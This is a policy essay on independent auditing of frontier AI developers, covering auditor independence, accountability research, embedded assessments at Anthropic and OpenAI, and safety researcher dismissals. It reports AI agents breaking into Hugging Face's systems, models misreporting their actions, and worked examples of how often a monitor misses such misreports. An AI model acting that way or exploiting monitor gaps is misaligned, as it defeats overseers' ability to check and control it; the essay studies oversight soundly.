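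Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. This would make each evaluator less dependent on a single company. But the forum's members are the developers, and if they decided who got the money, an evaluator would have to please all of them. In Gujarat, neither the plants nor the auditors controlled the fund or the assignments.

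Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show readers how far to trust an audit. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level, and they want the leading developers to reach the second level soon. Auditors at the second level would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. A safety team could also use the levels to judge whether an auditor is claiming more certainty than its access allows.

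They would also create a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that has overseen US accounting firms since the Enron scandal. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and have a second auditor repeat a review with the same access. It would be a non-profit that could pay more than the government does. The government would approve its standards, and many of its board members would come from outside both industries. The repeat reviews seem the most valuable part, given how badly auditors in Gujarat behaved when nobody checked their readings.

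The paper favours private auditors under public oversight, because governments may lack the staff to keep up and because private auditing would spread power over AI among more institutions. Biosecurity tests may be an exception, both because they can involve classified information and because even the test questions and answers can be dangerous, so it is safer for fewer organisations to hold them. A government institute could run such a test and tell the auditor whether the developer's conclusion was sound. The auditor would then check what the developer did with the result.

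### Whether there are enough qualified people

The strongest practical objection to all this is that few people can do the work, and developers want to hire them too. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train models. Strict rules about evaluators' shares and former employers shrink the pool further.

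The work may require fewer evaluators than it seems. If six developers each made four major releases a year, and each release needed six evaluators for five weeks, that would total 720 person-weeks, or about 16 full-time people working 45 weeks a year. These numbers are invented, and annual audits of whole companies would add to the workload. The hard part is finding 16 people who have no stake in the outcome and who together understand every kind of test.

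Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who have many of the necessary skills and might welcome the income. Few academics have seen how a developer prepares a model for release, so they would probably be most useful at first for repeating tests and checking statistics. The paper also proposes automating routine checks and creating several grades of accreditation, while allowing unaccredited specialists to do limited parts of an audit. Accreditation would help buyers find competent people, but it won't produce many of them by 31 December.

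Evaluators can also do fewer reviews and do them properly. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, its French counterpart advises evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise to start by working out which decision the results will inform. Staff would probably respect one thorough review of a release decision more than shallow reviews of ten.

### Selection criteria and warning signs

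Safety staff should help judge candidates' skill but shouldn't choose the winner, since they might prefer someone lenient. A company could give each candidate the file on an old release decision that contains several known mistakes. Staff would score the candidates' comments without knowing who wrote them, and the board committee or a regulator would choose among those who did well. If the best candidate lacks one skill, it can subcontract that work. A candidate's dependence on the developer is much harder to fix after the contract starts, so it should weigh more heavily than a missing skill.

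| Criterion | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Names of the people who will do the work, and tests they have built or found faults in | The experts in the proposal aren't on the schedule |
| Financial independence | Income, free services and shares connected to the developer | The evaluator couldn't pay its staff without this client |
| Freedom to criticise | Unfavourable findings it has published about past clients | It has never disputed a redaction |
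| Authority | The law or contract clause that entitles it to answers | The team under review can decline a question without giving a reason |
| Accuracy | Results of repeat tests by another evaluator | Its results cluster just inside developers' own limits |
| Fairness | Its procedure for correcting errors in a draft | Developers can change its conclusions as well as its facts |
| Confidentiality | A list of who will see each kind of information | It can't say who has read the files from its last review |
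| Fresh judgement | A date for replacing the lead evaluator | The same person has led every review of the company |

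## Deciding when and how evaluators should question staff

Experiments by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who developed much of the theory of felt accountability, suggest that even a well-chosen evaluator can do harm by asking questions too late or by revealing the answer they hope to hear. Safety researchers who know a few days before a decision that an outsider will ask about it can still change it, but if the questions come a month after launch, they have a decision to defend.

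### Three responses to being held accountable

Tetlock assumed that people save mental effort where they can. People who have not yet taken a position can simply adopt the audience's view if they know it. If they don't, they have to imagine what a critic might say, and so they start looking for weaknesses in their own reasoning. Tetlock called this pre-emptive self-criticism. People who have already taken a position mostly look for reasons why they were right, which is defensive justification.

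In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested all three responses on 325 people. The participants gave their views on capital punishment, a nuclear weapons freeze, affirmative action quotas and university tuition. Some were promised anonymity. The rest expected to justify their views in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom they either believed to be liberal or conservative or knew nothing about. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and the other half afterwards.

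Coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A person who called capital punishment barbaric and said nothing more scored 1. A person who weighed the horror of some crimes against the risk of executing someone innocent scored 3.

| Who would hear the justification | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
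| Someone whose views were unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking was most complex when they wrote before taking a position and didn't know their listener's views. Among those who had already taken a position, people who expected to justify it thought more simply than people who didn't. Taking a position did not have this effect by itself, since anonymous participants scored about the same whether or not they had taken one first.

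Participants who wrote before stating their position, and who knew their listener's politics, shifted towards the listener's views. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, anonymous participants averaged 4.80, those facing a liberal 5.49 and those facing a conservative 4.37. The shift disappeared among people who stated their position before writing, though Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to be automatic. It seems to have come from an honest effort to see the issue as the listener would. Safety staff are therefore most willing to criticise their own work when questioned early, but an evaluator can also sway them most easily then.

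All the accountable participants, including those who became defensive, knew before they took a position that they would have to justify their views. Advance notice was therefore not enough to prevent defensiveness, so anyone copying the design also needs to have safety staff set out their reasoning before they commit to a conclusion.

The experiment measured complexity, not correctness, and the best group scored only about half a point above the anonymous one. Political opinions also differ greatly from test results. But staff under review may feel much as the participants did. The accountable participants were more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 out of 7) but also had more fun (3.93 against 3.15), so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a nervous researcher is hiding something.

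### Whether professionals respond the same way

*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (Schillemans, 2022) adapted another of Tetlock's experiments for people who make judgements for a living. The participants read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt semi-public organisation whose chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. Half of the evidence pointed to guilt and half away from it. They couldn't take notes or reread earlier evidence. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified the rating from memory.

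The first two samples were 86 students and 77 regulatory professionals. In both, people who read the incriminating evidence last judged the executive more harshly. This recency effect was, if anything, slightly stronger among the professionals, although nearly half of them made no mistakes in recalling the evidence, compared with 8% of the students.

To make some participants in these samples feel accountable, the instructions said that someone would assess their judgement. This made no difference, and the debriefings suggested that people had overlooked the sentence. In a third sample, of 85 judges and other legal professionals, Schillemans told the accountable group plainly that they would explain themselves face to face to peers and professors. This group recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer errors, but its members were no more likely to weigh the two sides against each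 other instead of just listing points. Schillemans also concludes that accountability led people to take longer and removed the recency effect, but the test results reported for this sample cover only recall, errors and reasoning style.

Better recall and fewer errors are useful to a safety team, particularly when a case runs to hundreds of pages. But the gains came from a classroom exercise in which participants risked embarrassment at most.

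Most of the other evidence comes from settings even less like a working office. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour, but cautioned that the findings don't always transfer to public administration. Drawing on that review, Schillemans reports that 83% of this literature comes from laboratories and 73% from student samples. He adds that accountability most often makes people take longer to decide, and that its effects are consistently smaller for professionals.

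### When accountability does nothing or makes things worse

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), an earlier review, examines when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or adds to it. The effect depends largely on the source of the mistake. Accountability helps people who would have got the answer right with more care, but does little for those who lack the necessary knowledge. For example, expecting an interview won't teach a researcher that zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

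People who see their audience as illegitimate may assert their own views more vigorously or disengage from the task, according to the review quoted in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Beck's 2017 interview with Tetlock.

Accountability can also make people too thorough. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to make predictions about strangers, such as a student's grades. Some learned only that the student studied for 3 hours a week, or for 31. Others also learned that he played tennis a few times a month and that friends thought him honest, details that earlier raters had judged useless for predicting grades. These details made people's predictions less extreme, especially if they expected to justify their predictions. Accountable participants also made better use of additional relevant evidence, but they were no better at telling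 relevant evidence from useless details.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can easily contain one alarming result and 60 pages of reassuring but irrelevant ones. Staff who feel obliged to consider everything may then give the alarming result too little weight. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking them which few pieces of evidence the conclusion depends on, and whether it would still hold without the rest.

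### Judging the decision process or the outcome

Evaluators can judge how staff reached a decision (process accountability) or how it turned out (outcome accountability). Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that people who answer for their process are less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action and are better at judging how certain they should be.

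*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite in a much longer experiment. Over ten months, 1,850 volunteers forecast the answers to up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. After they had all received the same training, the researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy alone, process alone, or both equally. The process score rewarded explanations that other forecasters found useful and habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often.

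The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible answer and its actual value, 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A forecaster who gives 75% to the right answer and 25% to the wrong one scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2.

| Forecasters judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings of an explanation that led the reader to revise a forecast |
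|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The gap between the accuracy and process groups grew over time, even though the process group was following advice with a good record. A separate group that wasn't held accountable for anything did much worse, at 0.411. That comparison is weaker because the group wasn't randomly selected and had no training.

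Evaluators should be wary of the last column. People judged on process wrote more persuasive explanations, but readers who revised their forecasts after reading them gained no more accuracy than they did from other people's explanations. An evaluator who finds a safety team's explanation convincing has learned more about how well the team explains than about whether the model is safe.

Judging safety teams by what happens after release is harder than these results might suggest, because the forecasters saw about three questions resolved each month, whereas catastrophes are, we hope, very rare. Suppose each of one team's releases carries a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe and each of another's carries a 1 in 1,000 chance. After ten releases, the first team still has a 90% chance of having had no catastrophes (0.99¹⁰), and the second has a 99% chance. It would take about 300 releases without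 a catastrophe, or 75 years at four major releases a year, to be 95% confident that a team's risk per release was below 1 in 100 (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05).

Outcomes can mislead in other ways, and *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes several of them for intelligence analysts. A warning that leads someone to prevent the harm will look like a false alarm. When a decision-maker rejects an option, nobody sees its results, so there may never be evidence of what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it in October. People also manipulate the numbers they are judged on. Managers at H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising each year, adjusted the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. A safety team judged on incidents could start classifying more of them as minor.

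Tetlock and Mellers are just as sceptical of relying on process alone, which can decay into ritual and the trading of favours. A mixture seems best for a safety team, with the evaluator judging the reasoning behind a release and also asking for forecasts of things that happen often enough to check. The team might say, for instance, that it is 80% confident that a model will misreport its actions in fewer than 2% of real tasks in its first month. The Brier score would be 0.08 if the team was right and 1.28 if it was wrong. From twenty such forecasts, an evaluator could tell whether the team is habitually overconfident long before a catastrophe revealed it.

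### A procedure for questioning staff

The experiments suggest the following order of events. Nobody has tested the whole sequence at an AI developer.

1. When testing starts, the evaluator tells each person contributing to the decision that they will have to explain their part in it, whether the company releases the model or not. It does this in person or on a call, since people overlook a line in a document.
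2. The evaluator says which decision it will ask about and by what standard it will judge the reasoning. It doesn't comment on early results or hint at the answer it prefers.
3. Before the team discusses the results, each person writes a page giving a provisional view, the reasons for it, the options they rejected, and what evidence would change their mind. The evaluator receives a dated copy.
4. The evaluator questions staff while there is still time to run another test or change the terms of the release.
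5. At least one of the people asking starts from different assumptions. If the lead evaluator thinks that current tests underestimate deception, the second might think that most apparent deception is ordinary error.
6. The evaluators give their own opinions only after the staff have answered.

Managers can undo the second step. If the head of the company has already announced a launch date, staff know what management wants to hear, however discreet the evaluator is. The pages should therefore be finished before the company sets a date, or at least before anyone senior tells the team which result they hope for.

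The wording of questions may also matter. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to "justify/defend your views" with asking them to "help us to understand why you see things as you do". They think such small changes signal whether the questioner respects the person answering, although researchers have yet to study the effects fully. Evaluators can ask politely even when the contract requires staff to answer.

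### The same safety case before and after release

In the earlier invented example, the safety team found that a model misreported its actions in 16 of 1,000 test tasks, within its framework's limit of 2%. Suppose the team argues in its safety case, a document OpenAI now also requires, that a monitor will catch nearly all of these misreports. To test the monitor, the team wrote 200 misreports and planted them among ordinary tasks. The monitor caught 190, or 95%. At that rate, it would miss about 800 of the 16,000 misreports in the million tasks a day assumed earlier.

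An evaluator could put the same three questions to the researcher who designed the monitor test, either ten days before the release decision or six weeks after the launch. The answers might look like this:

| Question | Ten days before the decision | Six weeks after release |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you plant misreports and not use real ones? | They were quicker to produce, but they may be easier to spot | It is common practice and gives a cleaner measurement |
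| What else did you consider? | Running the monitor on the 16 real ones, though that's a small sample | A longer trial, which wouldn't have told us much |
| What would change your mind? | Catching clearly fewer of the real ones | A serious incident, and we haven't had one |

Every answer in the right-hand column could be true, but none addresses the possibility that the monitor misses real misreports, and the last relies on a clean record of only six weeks.

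The team can follow up on the earlier answers in an afternoon by running the monitor on the 16 real misreports. The monitor catches 11, or 69%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 89%, but even 89% is below 95%. If the monitor keeps missing 5 misreports in every 1,000 tasks, about 5,000 a day will get past it instead of 800. The team can then collect more real examples, improve the monitor, or recommend releasing the model only for uses where a false report does little damage.

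After launch, the same discovery would mean telling customers that a published claim was wrong and perhaps withdrawing a product they rely on. The researcher also has more to lose. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most extra resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A safety researcher whose release has gone badly may be in much the same position.

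Some reviews have to happen after release, because some problems only appear then. The evaluator should then rely more on what staff wrote before release and on rerunning tests, and less on how staff now explain their decisions. It can also ask the researcher how to test the monitor for the next version. Nobody has committed to an answer yet, so the researcher can admit that the last test was too easy without calling the launch a mistake.

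### When staff already know what the evaluator thinks

Safety researchers often know what their evaluators think, whereas Tetlock's participants could be kept from knowing a stranger's politics. METR, for example, publishes long reports on its methods and concerns. Evaluators and safety staff also read the same papers and may have worked together. A researcher who knows that a reviewer is worried about models cheating on tests may write a lot about cheating and very little about a dull security flaw that matters more.

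Experienced staff can still be tempted to conform. *Do the Right Thing* reports on a simulated meeting with working staff from several advertising agencies. The study found that accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was more accurate.

Conformity may also be temporary. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and snap back once the audience leaves. A safety team might agree with everything an evaluator recommends in March and return to its old methods by June. An evaluator could check for this by comparing the page a researcher wrote beforehand with what the researcher says in the interview. If the researcher's estimate has moved towards the evaluator's known opinion and no new evidence explains the change, the agreement is weak evidence that the researcher was persuaded.

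A developer and its evaluators can restore some of the uncertainty by publishing a pool of, say, 12 qualified reviewers with varied opinions, and drawing two by lot after staff have handed in their pages. Staff would know their questioners were competent, but couldn't write for a particular one. The pool should include people from outside the AI safety community, such as a security engineer or a statistician who has reviewed drug trials, because Tetlock and Mellers warn that reviewers who think too much alike can miss errors. The two reviewers should still agree on a single list of requests, to avoid the conflicting demands that Aleksovska and Schillemans studied.

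Evaluators face a harder choice about whether to publish their standards. Staff can fairly complain if an evaluator judges them by criteria it has kept secret, and a company can't prepare for a review without knowing what it covers. Yet Patil and colleagues point out that most laboratory studies got good results from process accountability while deliberately leaving people unsure what a good process was. When people know the approved procedure, they may follow it because it is easy to defend, even when it is inadequate.

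There is little direct evidence on whether general standards get more effort out of civil servants than specific rules do. Aleksovska tested this with an online scenario and a classroom experiment. According to Accountable Governance's *Behavioral studies of public sector accountability*, the study found only tentative support for the idea. That is too little to justify keeping standards vague.

An evaluator can instead publish the standards it will use to judge arguments without saying which conclusion it favours. American intelligence agencies have done something like this since at least 2007. The directive that Tetlock and Mellers quote requires analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives where appropriate. An analyst can meet these requirements whether they argue that a war is likely or unlikely.

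When a company publishes a numerical limit, such as 2%, its staff know which results will pass. Companies should publish such limits anyway, because otherwise nobody outside could check whether they had kept to them. The evaluator can still withhold which parts of the safety case it will examine most closely, much as inspectors withhold the date of an unannounced visit. It can also ask every researcher where the published standard fits this model badly, which staff can't answer by showing that they followed the standard.

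## Giving evaluators access to staff and protecting those who answer

Safety staff can explain a decision only to evaluators they meet, and they may not be candid if they could be fired for their answers. Until 2026, most evaluators tested models remotely. Developers have since let a few work in their offices. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been its main technical contact with METR, and he and the company disagree about why.

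### Working inside the company

Evaluators in an embedded assessment get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how to arrange one. It argues that many risks depend on how a company uses its own models internally, which outsiders can't judge from access to the models alone. When METR examined Anthropic's monitoring software in early 2026, for instance, it found a flaw that it called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

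Evaluators can use the systems, read the records and question the staff, and Charnock and colleagues expect most assessments to need all three. In the earlier monitoring example, an evaluator would find the 95% catch rate in the records but would have to learn about the test's weakness from the researcher. The evaluator would also need access to the monitor to try it on real misreports.

Staff also know how the company makes decisions when the written procedure is unclear or inconvenient, and evaluators can see this directly by attending release meetings. But staff may censor themselves in front of evaluators, or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't read.

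Anthropic has the most open arrangement so far. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, so it shows that information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. Anthropic's staff may tell METR whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

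Other evaluators get less access than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Only METR has reached the top tier.

### Seven choices in setting one up

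Charnock and colleagues list seven choices that developers and evaluators should settle before an assessment starts.

| Choice | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any system or practice that affects risk | At least the monitoring of AI agents used inside the company, the limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment |
| Information | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work, with a reason for every refusal |
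| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | At the developer's discretion, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Access rights, information handling, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance |
| Publication | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with the evaluator in editorial control |
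| Escalation | No set route, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee first, then the board; a government body if other routes fail, as assessments mature |

The recommended scope covers a company's internal use of AI. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to go further, but they leave other subjects out of their paper. An evaluator who wants to ask why a safety team cleared a model for public release should therefore make sure the scope includes release decisions from the start.

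A fixed period of access is easiest to plan, but it can end just as an evaluator finds something unexpected. Evaluators who are always present can keep investigating, and they can question staff before the company sets a launch date. But they will get to know the staff well, which can make criticism harder. One remedy in the paper is to have colleagues outside the developer review the embedded team's findings from time to time.

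Continuous assessment also takes a lot of people. To place a team of six at each of the five developers it has worked with, METR would need more technical staff than it has. Where evaluators can't maintain a permanent presence, Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic reviews as a stopgap, with further visits after serious incidents.

A developer that chooses when evaluators visit can invite them when it expects a good result. Inspectors of nuclear sites and food factories avoid this problem with unannounced visits, but an AI developer may need time to vet visitors and set up their access. Evaluators who already have desks and laptops at the developer could get much the same benefit by picking a recent decision at random and asking to speak that same day to the people involved.

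Publication has caused the most trouble. As late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

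Even narrow redactions can remove the information readers most want. METR reported in November on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, after studying about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewing employees. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could state its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

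A summary would take less work to prepare and would reveal fewer secrets, but readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Evaluators of AI models often lack the kind of standard that accountants use to check a company's books, so other experts need to see the evidence.

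Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

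The rule protects OpenAI against a report based on one person's mistake. But an employee's true and damaging statement may also be left out, and OpenAI may be able to work out who made it when Apollo asks for the attestation. Apollo could reduce that risk by first looking for a document or test that shows the same thing.

An evaluator also needs someone to turn to if the developer ignores a serious finding. The public report on METR's first assessment at Anthropic mentioned no formal route for this, although Anthropic acted quickly on some of the findings. A senior employee responsible for safety is a sensible first contact, but if the finding concerns that person's own decision, the evaluator should be able to go straight to the board.

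### Secrecy, legal exposure and staff time

Developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. An evaluator working in a developer's office may overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment, and employees may say more over lunch than they would in a formal interview. Reuters reported that the companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

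Working on site can also make secrets safer. Remote evaluators often need credentials that pass over the internet, and a thief could use them. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. At its own office, a developer can supply the laptops, log what evaluators open and check what leaves the building. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are examining and have read-only access to its systems. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor could pose less risk than an employee who can join one immediately.

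An assessment creates evidence that could be used against the developer in court. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for scrutiny may therefore expose itself to lawsuits that a more secretive rival avoids. The agreement can require evaluators to tell the developer about any legal demand for their records, if the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. Beyond that, Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would provide no assurance.

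Staff who talk to evaluators could be exposed, since a court could obtain interview notes that name them. Evaluators can store names separately from the notes and delete both on a schedule set in advance. They shouldn't decide case by case when to delete records, because destroying them when a lawsuit looks likely may be illegal.

Assessments also take time from staff who are usually busy. They have to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts, explain the systems and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh this extra work, but they don't estimate how many hours it takes. They suggest using standard contracts and a named liaison to reduce it.

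### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, includes the terms of the investigation.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July but spent six, partly because they raised concerns about the data. OpenAI invited them back for two more days after they questioned the data in their first report, and for another two after they wrote in their second that the data were incomplete.

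OpenAI set the period that the evaluators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation covered seven agreed questions. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans for fixing the problems. The evaluators could therefore report what the agents had done, but their task did not include judging whether OpenAI's staff had responded well. METR did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before publication, and checking its claims was also out of scope.

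METR took no payment but accepted API credits to run OpenAI's models for its experiments, and estimates that it spent about $400,000 of them. It needed a lot of computing because it had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse. If all three evaluators were present on all six days, each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

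OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

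In a footnote, METR again acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with developers. It also knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement when it drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. METR still stands by its claims and conclusions on the questions it was asked. It adds that OpenAI was very forthcoming and that the exercise set a strong precedent.

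Critics object to the terms of the evaluation more than to its findings. Charnock and colleagues point out that the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure, and that OpenAI had a very broad right to redact. Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards and laws, companies can dictate how outsiders examine them. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had warned internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property.

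METR's admission helps readers, but they still can't tell which passages would have been different. An evaluator can stand by every sentence in a report and still have softened its emphasis or dropped a criticism. But an evaluator that nobody invites back can't find anything out. A second reviewer could compare the private and public reports and say whether the differences matter. Legally requiring developers to admit investigators after a serious incident would go further, because METR would no longer have to worry about not being invited back.

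### The dismissal of three researchers

Korbak became OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times ran under the title *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused, but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher on the encrypted app Signal. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings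 at the same hour and dismissed them.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by using unsanctioned channels to talk to a third party. It gave him no details of what he had said, or when, and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's own Slack as well as on Signal.

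Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. He had been working on a proposal that developers should not build models whose reasoning humans can't read. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He also says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

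Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It has referred to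 a further breach of trust but hasn't publicly explained it.

The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, or who spoke to The Information. No one has published the permission Balesni says he had, which might show whether it covered private messages as well as meetings. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi criticizes the company but acknowledges that it may have legal reasons for saying little. The researchers are also guessing at OpenAI's motives. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni later said part of him wished it had only been a badly run investigation by tired people.

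Whatever the reason, the dismissals may have made it harder for evaluators to get honest answers. Korbak says that former colleagues are afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it themselves, so their fear would be understandable even if the dismissals were justified.

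On 8 October, the three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how employees may deal with external safety organisations. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to work less with METR, but in November the company signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR. Thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

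### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This group probably includes much of a safety team. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

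An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway, for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who report a suspected violation of the law to the government or to a superior. It doesn't stop employers from acting against people who disclose trade secrets, a serious limitation at a company that treats much of its research as secret.

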